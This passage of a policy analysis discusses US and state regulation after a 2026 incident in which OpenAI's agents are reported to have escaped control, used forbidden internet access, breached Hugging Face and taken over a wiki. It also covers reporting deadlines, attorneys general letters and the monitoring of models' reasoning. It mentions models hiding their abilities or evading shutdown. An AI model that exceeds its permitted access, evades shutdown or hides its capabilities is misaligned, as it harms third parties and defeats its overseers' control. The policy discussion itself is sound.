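The Kill Switch Act fits the incident best. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), loss of control could trigger an order, as could a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade shutdown. So could conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, thresholds far below the 50 deaths and $1 billion in the state laws. If a model had already escaped, Homeland Security would not have to wait for either threshold to be met.

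A duty to report would have helped less than it seems unless the clock started early. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period had started when OpenAI discovered the agents' activity on July 19, the report would have been due on July 22. By then the company had already told the public, and the break-in at Hugging Face had happened ten days earlier. If the period had started in late May, when a team first saw forbidden internet access, the government would have known about that access more than a month before the attack.

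When the reporting period starts therefore matters more than its length. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* explains that New York's 72 hours can begin once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the same rule covered escapes in which nobody was hurt, a company would have a strong reason to get what one team notices to the people who file reports. But cautious companies might report every odd event, and a small office could miss the serious ones.

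### What 26 attorneys general asked of Congress

On September 24, 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa released a letter asking Congress to regulate AI immediately. Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they want in any federal law:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks;
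- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- experienced people making safety decisions free of pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

The signatories wrote that they were using existing state laws to hold developers accountable, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Attorneys general usually defend their own powers, but here they accept that those powers work mostly after the damage is done. They ask the federal government, not the states, to oversee model testing. They do not say that states should stop regulating AI, and their last demand would give them more to enforce.

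They also would not rely on the companies to prevent these harms. The laboratories may be able to do so, they wrote, but "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed". As evidence, they cited another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. They said OpenAI disclosed it only after news reports appeared, according to Connecticut Daily Intel.

The group was barely bipartisan, and Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond is the only Republican in it whom Connecticut Daily Intel identifies. But the 15 Republicans who wrote in early August were worried about the same incident, and they demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain risky tests. Only Drummond signed both letters, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one, but none of them could simply order the tests to stop.

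Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, signed the September letter and said that the state was doing "everything we can through legislation and litigation on our own". That overstates it, because Connecticut could have copied California's reporting rules and chose not to. But Tong is a nonvoting member of the state's AI working group, so he can raise the subject there before the group reports in February.

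### The opposite worry: neglect of present harms

A regulator built around catastrophes could neglect harms to consumers and workers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan defines safety as preventing severe dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that accelerates its own development. This definition omits discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although such harms drive most AI regulation. Khan considers the narrow definition defensible because it covers the catastrophic risks, but also calls it convenient because it moves the burden from developers to the government.

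Protection against biased hiring tools is one thing that could get lost. Such a tool may routinely mark down older applicants without causing an incident that makes the news. Most of the federal frontier bills would give these applicants nobody to complain to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already handles job discrimination, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning rules that look neutral but hurt one group more than another. Biased software often causes this kind of harm, so the applicants now depend more on state officials.

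Neglect can also happen without any change in the law. After the September 11 attacks, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, which concentrated on terrorism. Many critics later blamed the move for part of the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. After events like those of July 2026, an AI agency might assign its best people to escaped models and leave hiring complaints unaddressed. State offices could do the same. Connecticut's attorney general needs seven more employees to enforce the whole 2026 act, and one large frontier case could occupy all of them.

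Preemption is the more direct threat. OpenAI's plan would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of litigation over the line between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection. A company facing a state rule on biased outputs could argue that the rule was really about model safety and therefore preempted.

These are good reasons to design a frontier regulator carefully, but they are a weak argument against having one at all, because leaving OpenAI's tests unsupervised does not help a rejected applicant. Congress could give the regulator a separate budget and leave rules on the use of AI with other officials, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly does. A government can also cover both subjects in one law, as the European Union does. CSIS judged the EU's rules broader than those of any American state in the models and harms they cover.

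### Which gaps remain

Some dangers still fall outside every AI mandate. No American AI law in force requires a developer to report an escaped model that has hurt nobody, unless the model's deception is serious enough to require a report. California, New York and Illinois could each close this gap by amending a definition. Models that a company never releases are harder to cover, because most federal testing and most proposed approval rules apply to models planned for release.

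Other gaps concern the offices' powers. California's emergency office could not have inspected OpenAI's systems or halted the test even if it had received a full report on July 12. The New York and Illinois offices will have the same limits in 2027. Amending the definition of an incident would give these offices better information, but a legislature would have to grant the power to inspect systems or stop a test separately.

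Other bodies have a mandate and some power but lack the staff or access to use them. On November 17, 2026, about six weeks before New York's frontier law takes effect, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it and was still hiring for the unit, according to EconoTimes. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

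Even the independent investigators had limited access. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had seen irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, Mission Local reported. A government investigator with a subpoena would not have to accept such terms, but would need staff who could understand the records.

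More reports and more investigators would still not have helped much in June, when OpenAI itself did not understand what its agents were doing. The company had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that estimate was made with hindsight and may be too generous. Even so, a rule requiring developers to monitor every high-risk internal test would probably have helped more in July than any reporting deadline. No state office has the power to write such a rule, but under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could make this monitoring a minimum requirement for large developers' safety frameworks.
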